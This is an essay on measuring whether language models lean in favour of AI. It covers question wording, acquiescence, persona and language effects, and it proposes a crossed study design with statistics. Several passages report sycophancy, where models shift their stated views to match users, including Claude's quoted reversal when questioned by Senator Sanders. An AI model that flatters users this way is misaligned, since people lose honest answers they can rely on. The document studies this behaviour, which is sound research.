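People often agree with both favourable and unfavourable statements about AI. Most of the British adults in Enock and Margetts' survey were enthusiastic about chatbots, and most were also worried, so a questionnaire that asked about only one of these feelings would have given a one-sided picture.

The strength of the wording matters as well. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, and 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century on the level of all-out nuclear war. Some said the comparison was far too strong and that they would have agreed with a milder one.

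Wording can change a model's advice even when the facts stay the same. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for advice on high-stakes decisions, stating the same probability as either a chance of gain or a chance of loss. The recommendation changed category in 32.4% of cases. Most of these changes were to or from an uncertain answer rather than direct reversals, but they exceeded the ordinary variation between repeated answers.

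None of those decisions concerned AI, but a similar check would work for risk estimates. A model that gives a 10% probability of an AI catastrophe should give a 90% probability of avoiding one. If it gave 80% instead, its second answer would imply a 20% risk, twice its first estimate.

### Agreement and the order of the options

People tend to agree with survey statements whatever the content, which psychologists call acquiescence. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Daniel Braun (2025) tested five models for it with questions about legal texts. He asked each question both as a choice between two labels, such as "valid" and "void", and as a yes/no question about the first label. In English, GPT-4o chose the first label 63% of the time but answered "yes" to the yes/no version only 37% of the time.

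Braun's figures seem to show that the models became more likely to reject whatever label the question proposed, though he concludes that they were biased towards the word "no", whether it meant agreement or disagreement. When he asked whether the models *disagreed* that the label applied, "no" meant accepting it, yet all five models accepted the label less often than they had chosen it in the neutral version. For GPT-4o the share fell from 63% to 43%.

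*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models strongly favour "yes" and others "no", so researchers cannot apply the same correction to all of them.

Mixing favourable and unfavourable statements cancels such habits only if the mix is even. The General Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence Scale, which *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes, has 12 favourable statements and 8 unfavourable ones, such as "I think Artificial Intelligence is dangerous". Suppose a model rejects every statement with a 2 out of 5. After reversing the unfavourable answers from 2 to 4, the average over all 20 would be

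(12 × 2 + 8 × 4) / 20 = 2.8

so the model would look slightly negative about AI. Scoring the two groups of statements separately, as the scale does, makes the habit visible.

Asking each question in two opposite versions separates a lean from a habit of agreeing. If L is the score without the habit and a is the pull towards agreement, then

score on the favourable statement = L + a

reversed score on the opposite statement = L − a

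L is the average of the first answer and the reversed second answer, and a is half their difference. Suppose a model gives 4.2 to "AI does more good than harm" and 2.6 to "AI does more harm than good". Reversing the second answer gives 3.4, so L is 3.8 and a is 0.4. The model leans pro-AI in both versions, but less strongly than its first answer alone suggests. Röttger and colleagues cite an earlier study of political views in which GPT-3.5 showed a similar pattern. When the statements were negated, it stayed on the same side of the test but looked much more centrist.

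The order of the options can also have a large effect. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), a study of how well models represent demographic groups, presented answer scales in their original order and in reverse. Answers shifted towards the later options, and the averages for the two orders differed by about 0.20 on a 0-to-1 scale. That equals 0.8 points on a 1-to-5 scale, so using only one order would shift answers by 0.4 points from the average of both. The gap between models and people in Bojić and colleagues' study was also 0.8 points, so an effect this large could account for half of it if the favourable answers always came last in their questionnaire.

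### Answering as an AI or as a person

No published experiment appears to have asked models the same questions about AI with and without the instruction "You are an AI assistant". Tice and colleagues tried the instruction but tested the models' behavior, not their opinions of AI. The older models in Bo and colleagues' study gave an "LLM agent" lower trust ratings than an "algorithm", but those labels described the adviser, not the model giving the rating.

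A model given no persona instruction still answers in a persona, because the assistant is its default character. It can also be unclear whether an answer is the model's own or its guess at what a person would say. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) reports that GPT-4 introduced its questionnaire answers with phrases such as "From a simulated human perspective", while GPT-3.5 answered after agreeing to pretend.

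Giving the model a human name and job causes a different problem, because a model playing a nurse or a software engineer may reproduce what it has learned about the views of people in that job. A single character therefore cannot represent people in general. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) compares 275 characters with a generic assistant in 13 models, using prompts in which users give an opinion and invite agreement. Asking the same range of characters neutral questions about AI would show whether the assistant is unusually favorable toward AI or near the middle of that range.

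An instruction can change a model's lean without assigning it a persona. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which more than 10,000 people in the United States rated 24 models' answers to political questions. On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the answers as left-leaning. Telling the models to be neutral reduced the slant people saw. If this also works for questions about AI, a company could remove much of a visible pro-AI lean from its chatbot with one line in the system prompt, but researchers who tested the same model without that line would still find the lean.

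### The language of the prompt

Kauk used only an English prompt, so his comparison of US and Chinese models looks at where the models came from and does not test whether the language of the conversation matters.

The evidence on how language affects models' answers comes from political questions. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to direct questions on 24 issues with their answers under four other ways of prompting, including changing the language. Changing the language altered a model's stance 30 times. This count is generous because, when an issue had two alternative languages, a different stance in either one counted as a change. Some models were much steadier than others. Across all four methods, Mistral changed its stance on 19 of the 24 issues, while Grok-3-mini changed least.

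According to the study, answers differ between languages because a prompt in a given language makes a model rely more on the arguments common in that language's training text. Turkish and Greek prompts, for instance, could lead to different answers about disputed islands in the Aegean. The same could happen with AI if writing about it is warmer in one language than in another. The regional differences Piper and Pearman found in news about AI are not evidence of such a difference, because all the articles they studied were in English.

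Translation can also change how a model reacts to the format of a question. The shift that Braun found in English did not appear consistently in German or Polish. So a model that seems less favorable to AI in German might only be answering yes/no questions differently.

### When the user has an opinion

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) showed that assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta adjusted their feedback on a text to match the user's stated preferences. *FramingQA* (2026) distinguishes sycophancy from the effect of a loaded question. A model asked "How is AI destroying privacy?" may accept the question's assumption without trying to please anyone.

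*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) has the closest measurement on an AI-related subject. It tested three small open models on statements about NLP. In each prompt, a user described themselves, gave their opinion of a statement and asked whether the model agreed with it. The finished models sided with the user in 85% to 95% of the answers that took a side.

A model that ignored the user would still agree with them half the time if users' opinions were evenly divided. If a model follows the user in a share s of cases and ignores them in the rest, then

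agreement = s + (1 − s)/2

and so s = 2 × agreement − 1. SmolLM3's agreement rate of 85.3% means that it followed the user about 71% of the time. The highest rate, Tülu 3's 95.3%, is less impressive than it looks, because more than a quarter of that model's replies took no clear side and the researchers discarded them. Counting those replies, it sided with the user at most 69% of the time. The statements resemble those in the 2022 survey of NLP researchers, which also covered catastrophe, but Yang and colleagues report no separate figure for questions about AI's dangers.

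The base versions of the three models, which had no post-training, already sided with the user in 67% to 78% of their answers on NLP. Some of this may be text prediction, since a text that introduces a researcher with a firm opinion and then asks a question is likely to continue with that researcher's answer. Many researchers blame sycophancy on the later stage of post-training that uses people's preferences between answers, but in Yang and colleagues' tests, that stage increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons.

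The best-known reversal on AI policy occurred in a single conversation. IBTimes UK reports that Bernie Sanders, a US senator, published a video on 19 March 2026 in which he questioned Claude about AI and privacy. Techdirt's *Bernie Sanders “Interviewed” A Chatbot To Expose AI’s Secrets* (2026) quotes the exchange. Sanders asked about a moratorium on AI data centres, and Claude replied that strict rules on data might work better. Sanders objected that AI companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars to prevent such rules. Claude answered, "You're absolutely right, Senator. I was being naive about the political reality," and went on to call a moratorium "a pragmatic response".

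Techdirt treats this as sycophancy, but Sanders had also given Claude a new reason, that the rules will never pass. Someone who prefers rules to a moratorium could sensibly change their mind on learning that. We also don't know what instructions Claude had received. Mike Masnick, who wrote the article, then did his own interview with Claude, after telling it that he wanted to show how silly such interviews were. Claude criticised Sanders' questions and defended Anthropic's business model. Gizmodo relays a similar anecdote from an X user, who said Claude stressed the scale of data collection to "Sanders" and played it down to "Trump".

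*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) describes a way to separate pressure from persuasion. The researchers first ask a neutral question to find the model's usual stance, then ask it again while stating a preference for the opposite view, without arguing for it. For example, suppose Claude usually opposed a moratorium on data centres. A user could say, "I'd like a moratorium on data centres. Is it a good idea?" If Claude now supported one, no new evidence could explain the change.

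Models give way more often when users argue with them. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, had a language model play the user in five-turn conversations with 13 assistants. The conversations, in Brazilian Portuguese, covered 38 subjects, mostly in politics and economics, though one was whether AI can be conscious. On each subject, one simulated user supported a claim, another opposed it and a third was undecided. The study counted an assistant as sycophantic if it ended up on whichever side the user had taken. The median rate of sycophancy was 50% when users asked for the assistant's opinion and 79% when they argued their case without asking. The users who argued gave facts and examples, so some of the changes may reflect persuasion rather than sycophancy.

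Users can also change a model's answers. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) reports that when people reasoned step by step, the model changed its response 41% of the time. Changes of position became rarer as the conversations went on. Some opinions are also firmer than others. In *Echoes of Agreement* (2025), models kept their position on whether governments should penalise businesses that mislead the public, but not on whether punishment matters more than rehabilitation. It is unclear whether their positions on AI regulation would be as firm as the first or as changeable as the second.

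Sycophancy also varies by model and topic. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) ranks Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the least sycophantic of the models it compares, and reports more sycophancy about personal conflicts than about conflicts at work. Rates measured on other topics may therefore be poor estimates for conversations about AI.

A sycophantic chatbot would match each user's view of AI, so sycophancy alone would not make it consistently pro-AI. Far more US adults told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI than said the opposite, so a chatbot that mirrored them would sound worried more often than enthusiastic.

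A model could still show a lean by giving way to some users more than others. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) finds that models are more receptive to users on one political side than on the other. Researchers could test for a similar asymmetry on AI by comparing how often a model drops an unfavourable view of AI when an enthusiast argues against it with how often it drops a favourable view when a critic does. If the rates were 60% and 40%, mirroring the user could not explain the 20-point difference, provided that the two users argued equally well and the model held the two views equally firmly.

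## A test that could decide between the explanations

The studies so far used different models, questions and reference points, so comparing their results cannot show why they conflict. A single study that varied these systematically could distinguish between at least five explanations.

- Models have one general lean in favour of AI. If so, they should favour it on every kind of question, in every wording, and more than they favour other technologies.
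- AI comes to mind easily, but models don't especially approve of it. It should then appear in lists of the worst careers and gravest dangers as often as in lists of the best, and get ordinary ratings when a question names it.
- Models are optimistic about all new technology. They should then favour biotechnology or quantum computing about as much as AI.
- Models echo what people have written on each subject. The lean should then change direction from one subject to another, following the tone of the text.
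- Answers depend on the wording, with no stable lean underneath. The apparent lean should then vanish or reverse when the wording does.

The third explanation has a parallel in people. *Conditional Values* (2026) reports that, in survey data from many countries, a general belief in the benefits of science and technology was the best predictor of a favourable view of AI. Trabelsi and colleagues concede that their salary comparison cannot rule out a general bias towards high technology. Even within one occupation, an AI job title may sound more high-tech than the title they matched it with.

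Several of these explanations could be partly right, so the study should estimate how much each one contributes.

### Crossing the conditions

In a crossed design, every model answers every question in every version. This keeps a difference between questions from being mistaken for a difference between models. The study could be set up like this:

| What varies | Versions | Number |
|---|---|---|
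| Question | 15 each of advice lists, numerical estimates, attitude statements and risk estimates | 60 |
| Technology | AI, biotechnology, quantum computing | 3 |
| Direction | Favourable, reversed | 2 |
| Phrasing | Paraphrases with the same meaning | 4 |
| Persona | None, AI assistant, ordinary person | 3 |
| Language | English and two others | 3 |
| Model | Current models from several developers | 20 |
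| Run | Repeats of the same prompt | 3 |

That makes 777,600 answers, which would cost roughly $8,000 at the average price Kauk paid, about a cent per call. Trust in algorithms and label effects are missing from the table because they have no obvious counterpart in biotechnology. They would need separate experiments.

The questions about AI, biotechnology and quantum computing should differ only in the technology's name. Two comparison technologies are better than one because each has its own peculiarities. Biotechnology has well-known catastrophic risks, such as engineered diseases, while quantum computing is closer to AI because it is also a branch of computing. Neither gets as much attention as AI, so the comparison can't fully separate a lean towards AI from a lean towards whatever is most in the news.

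Reversed questions also make the lists more informative. Suppose AI appeared in 75% of lists of the best careers and 65% of lists of the worst. Its average prominence would be 70%, but only the 10-point difference would suggest approval.

The researchers should choose the reference points and publish them before collecting any answers. Otherwise they could pick whichever comparison gives the more striking result, for example by choosing between the median and the mean of the AI researchers' risk estimates. Where records exist, as for salaries, they should be the reference points. A representative sample of people could answer the other questions in the same languages as the models. Even then, a concept such as an attitude may not mean the same thing in a model as in a person, as Ye and colleagues warn.

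### Why the study needs reversed questions and paraphrases

Consistent answers are poor evidence of an attitude if all the questions are worded in the same direction. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models 29 tests of personality and attitudes to risk. The models looked highly consistent on tests with few or no reversed items, but their consistency fell to nearly zero on tests where about half the items were reversed.

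They also compared answers to items such as "I worry about things" with answers to opposites such as "I keep my cool". People who agreed with one kind tended to disagree with the other, with a correlation of −0.82. Across models the correlation was +0.68, so a model that gave high answers to one kind tended to give high answers to both. Under Meyer and colleagues' assumptions, the share of the variation between respondents that comes from such habits is

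share = (1 + ρ) / 2

where ρ is the correlation. This gives 9% for people and 84% for models. Across all five personality traits, the share was 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models. The more capable commercial models had weaker habits but still had them.

None of the tests were about AI. The shares also measure only differences between models. If every model had the same favourable attitude to AI, that attitude would add nothing to the variation between them, and the share could still be 90%.

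Paraphrases guard against a different mistake, which is treating a model's general sensitivity to wording as bias. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and a model changed its answer to 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed almost as many answers (14.1%). When they reanalysed an earlier study of medical advice with paraphrases as the baseline, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant.

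Replacing "artificial intelligence" with "biotechnology" likewise changes both the wording and the subject. To show that the subject matters, the swap must have a larger effect than a paraphrase that alters about as much of the prompt, since heavier paraphrasing changed more answers.

Some real effects can still be detected against this baseline. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues asked models whether the subject of a biography was a professor or a nurse. Making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, enough to turn an even chance into 38%. For the larger of the two models, however, this changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did, because most of the probabilities were too far from even for the shift to change the answer. A study of AI should therefore measure the size and direction of each shift as well as the number of changed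 answers.

### The statistical model

The answers have to be on a common scale before salaries can be combined with probabilities. One way is to divide each departure from the reference point by the standard deviation of people's answers to the same question. The analysis can then split the departure into parts:

yᵢⱼₖᵣ = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + γₖ + (αβ)ᵢⱼ + (αγ)ᵢₖ + (βγ)ⱼₖ + εᵢⱼₖᵣ

- yᵢⱼₖᵣ is how far model *i*'s answer departs from the reference in AI's favour, on question type *j*, in wording *k* and run *r*. Here a "wording" is one combination of direction, phrasing, persona and language.
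- μ is the general term, the average departure over all models, question types and wordings.
- αᵢ is how much more model *i* favours AI than the average model does.
- βⱼ is how much question type *j* raises or lowers the departure, and γₖ is the same for wording *k*.
- (αβ)ᵢⱼ is any extra lean that model *i* has on question type *j*.
- (αγ)ᵢₖ is any extra effect that wording *k* has on model *i*.
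- (βγ)ⱼₖ is any extra effect that wording *k* has on question type *j*.
- εᵢⱼₖᵣ is noise, including the variation from one run to the next.

All the terms except μ average to zero, so they describe departures from the general level. A full analysis would add terms for the individual questions and use separate terms for direction, phrasing, persona and language. Popov similarly divides a label's effect into a persistent part and a part specific to one document.

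The same equation can be fitted to the answers about biotechnology and quantum computing. Subtracting the general term for a comparison technology gives

μ(difference) = μ(AI) − μ(comparison)

Each explanation predicts a different pattern in these estimates.

| Explanation | Expected estimates |
|---|---|
| General lean | μ(AI) and μ(difference) are both clearly positive, and μ + βⱼ is positive for every question type |
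| Prominence without approval | (βγ)ⱼₖ is large for lists, positive for "best" and negative for "worst"; departures on ratings are near zero |
| Optimism about new technology | μ(AI) is positive, but μ(difference) is near zero |
| Echo of what people write | βⱼ is large, with opposite signs for different subjects |
| Wording alone | γₖ or (βγ)ⱼₖ is large, but μ + βⱼ is near zero for every question type |

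Leaving out the interaction between model and question would be risky. *Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) used a similar equation to analyse 74.9 million ratings of words by ten open models on 14 scales, such as pleasantness and concreteness. On average, 16.9% of the variation came from particular models rating particular words in their own way, after allowing for any general tendency to give high or low ratings. The figure ranged from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for how masculine or feminine a word seemed. Models may likewise differ in which AI questions they answer favourably.

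### More wordings or more runs?

Repeating a prompt reduces only the noise between runs. Averaging five runs gave Kauk a reliable measure of how each model answers one English prompt. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that agreement between runs does not show how a model would answer another prompt.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a formula for the uncertainty that remains. For one model and one question, a simplified version is

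variance of the average = σ²(wording) / V + σ²(noise) / (V × R)

where V is the number of wordings, R is the number of runs of each, and the two σ² terms are the variances due to wording and noise. Suppose, as an invented example, that these are 16 and 100. One wording run 100 times gives a variance of 16 + 1 = 17, or a standard error of 4.1. Ten wordings run ten times each also take 100 calls, but they give 1.6 + 1 = 2.6, or a standard error of 1.6. Even a million runs of the single wording could not bring the standard error below 4.

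Wording doesn't always matter this much. When Messing used language models to judge the safety of answers, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. Messing recommends a small pilot study to find the largest source of error before spending the rest of the budget.

### An invented example

The numbers in this table are made up. They are average departures for a group of models, with 100 points equal to one standard deviation of people's answers. A positive number means a departure in the technology's favour.

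| Question type | Direction | AI | Biotechnology | AI minus biotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career advice | Favourable | +34 | +26 | +8 |
| Career advice | Reversed | +26 | +18 | +8 |
| Catastrophe risk | Favourable | −24 | 0 | −24 |
| Catastrophe risk | Reversed | −32 | −8 | −24 |
| Average | | +1 | +9 | −8 |

The models' career advice favours AI by 30 points, and their risk estimates count against it by 28. These nearly cancel out, so the general term for AI is only μ = +1, which by itself suggests no lean, while β is +29 for careers and −29 for risk. Favourable wording adds 4 points and reversed wording subtracts 4, so wording explains very little.

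Subtracting the results for biotechnology reduces the lean toward AI in career advice from 30 points to 8, so most of that lean is enthusiasm for new technology. The lean against AI on risk falls only from 28 points to 24, so most of it is specific to AI. The average moves from almost zero to −8, a lean against AI. The effect of the wording disappears because it was the same for both technologies.

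The result after subtraction should not replace the original one. A student whose chatbot overstates the prospects of AI and biotechnology equally still gets a misleading picture of AI. The original result measures how far the advice departs from the reference, and the result after subtraction measures how much of that departure is specific to AI. An error in the biotechnology reference point would also carry over into the result after subtraction.

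Opposite leans like these would fit the idea that models echo separate bodies of writing, but they could also come from a single expectation that AI will become very powerful. Researchers could test this by asking the questions again and telling the models to assume that AI progress stops today. If a single expectation causes both leans, both should shrink.

### Do different measures agree?

If a model has a general attitude to AI, different ways of measuring it should give similar results. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) noted in a survey of early research on models' opinions that measurements of other attitudes often vary with the method used.

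*Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) asked models about a tax in two ways. When asked for the most it would pay, Claude Haiku gave median answers between $575 and $1,650 a year, depending on the scenario. When asked to vote on a fixed amount, it voted yes to $3,000 every time, even though the prompt gave it a lower income. Letting Haiku reason before naming its maximum multiplied the answer by 2.8. A model could likewise express doubts about AI on a questionnaire and approve of it in a yes/no vote.

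The AI study should also offer a neutral option on attitude statements but ask for a definite choice when it measures advice. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares the values models endorse in the abstract with the choices they make in concrete situations. The two agreed much better when models could answer the abstract questions neutrally, which removed weak preferences. When models could also answer neutrally in the concrete situations, many did so nearly every time, and the agreement vanished.

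Psychologists check whether different measures of a trait agree by using a multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations between several traits, each measured in several ways. Here the traits would be attitudes to AI and to biotechnology, and the methods would be ratings and advice. If both methods measure the same attitude, models that rate AI highly should also recommend it more than other models do. That correlation should be stronger than the one between ratings of AI and ratings of biotechnology, which could come from a habit of giving high ratings.

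Such a comparison needs many models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares two personality questionnaires across 25 models. The strongest of the 25 correlations between them was 0.53, which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The 20 models in the design above would be enough to estimate an average lean but probably not to show whether the measures agree.

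### Changing the training

Varying the prompt shows when a lean appears but not where it came from. Suppose models favour AI in career advice, and most writing about AI careers is enthusiastic. The models may have copied that enthusiasm, or post-training may have taught them to sound upbeat. Researchers can only tell these explanations apart by changing the training.

A first test could use the public models from Tice and colleagues, which were trained with and without most text about AI. If the echo explanation is right, removing that text should weaken both the enthusiasm about careers and the fear of catastrophe but leave answers about biotechnology the same. If those answers changed too, the filter would have altered more than the model's picture of AI.

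A more decisive experiment would train one model without text about AI careers and another without text about AI dangers. If models echo their training text on each topic, the first would lose its lean on career questions but keep its risk estimate, while the second would keep the lean but change its risk estimate. If one general attitude shapes both answers, both models should change on both questions.

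Each version would need several training runs. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared ten small models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. On one test of social stereotypes, the models' overall scores differed by at most 3.9 percentage points, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by up to 19.4. If each version were trained only once, a ten-point gap between two versions on one type of AI question could therefore be chance. Repeating the training at full size would take a lot of computing, since each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip. Models as small as those in the stereotype study would need far less.

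Yahia and colleagues also offer a way to question models that cannot yet follow instructions. They compare the probability a model gives to two sentences that differ in one word or phrase. For AI, the sentences might be "Artificial intelligence will make people's lives better" and the same sentence ending in "worse". The lean is then

lean = ln P(favourable sentence) − ln P(unfavourable sentence)

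"Better" may be the more common word, so the comparison technology is needed here too. If the result were 0.40 for AI and 0.35 for biotechnology, only 0.05 would be specific to AI.

Asking these questions at successive stages would show when a lean appears. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* covers more than 780 saved versions of models. In one of them, social bias rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining, and overall it changed little afterwards. It also rose together with the link between the model's preferences and the words that occurred near each other in its training text. The usual measure of such co-occurrence is pointwise mutual information:

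PMI(a, b) = ln[P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

If "AI" and "promising" each appeared in 1% of passages, they would appear together by chance in 0.01%. If they appeared together in 0.02%, the PMI would be ln 2, or about 0.69. Before testing any model, researchers could compute the PMI of "AI" with favourable and unfavourable words, separately for text about careers and text about catastrophe.

Opinions may not develop the same way as stereotypes. In *Value Drifts* (2025), models' stances on topics such as abortion formed in the first stage of post-training, when the models learned from example conversations, and barely changed when they were later trained on people's preferences between answers. A pro-AI lean already present after pretraining would support the echo explanation. A lean that first appeared with the example conversations would point to the assistant persona, and one that appeared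 later would point to human feedback. Researchers could test this without training a model by comparing the public versions of OLMo 3, as *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) does for emotion concepts.

### What would count for and against a general lean

The researchers should decide in advance how small a lean is too small to matter. If they choose 10 points on the scale used in the invented example, the strongest evidence for a general lean would be a 95% interval entirely above 10 for the difference between AI and each comparison technology. The difference should also be positive for all four question types, in both directions, and in every language.

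If models leaned in opposite directions on different types of question, that would count against a general pro-AI lean, even if each lean were large. So would a difference between AI and the comparison technologies whose interval lay entirely between −10 and +10. An interval from −15 to +25 would not, because the study would be too imprecise to distinguish a large lean from none.

Some results would support a narrower claim. If the models favored AI on careers, salaries and attitudes but not on risk, "pro-AI" would fairly describe their advice but not their forecasts. If the lean appeared when a model answered as an AI assistant but not when it answered as an ordinary person, the lean would come from the assistant persona.
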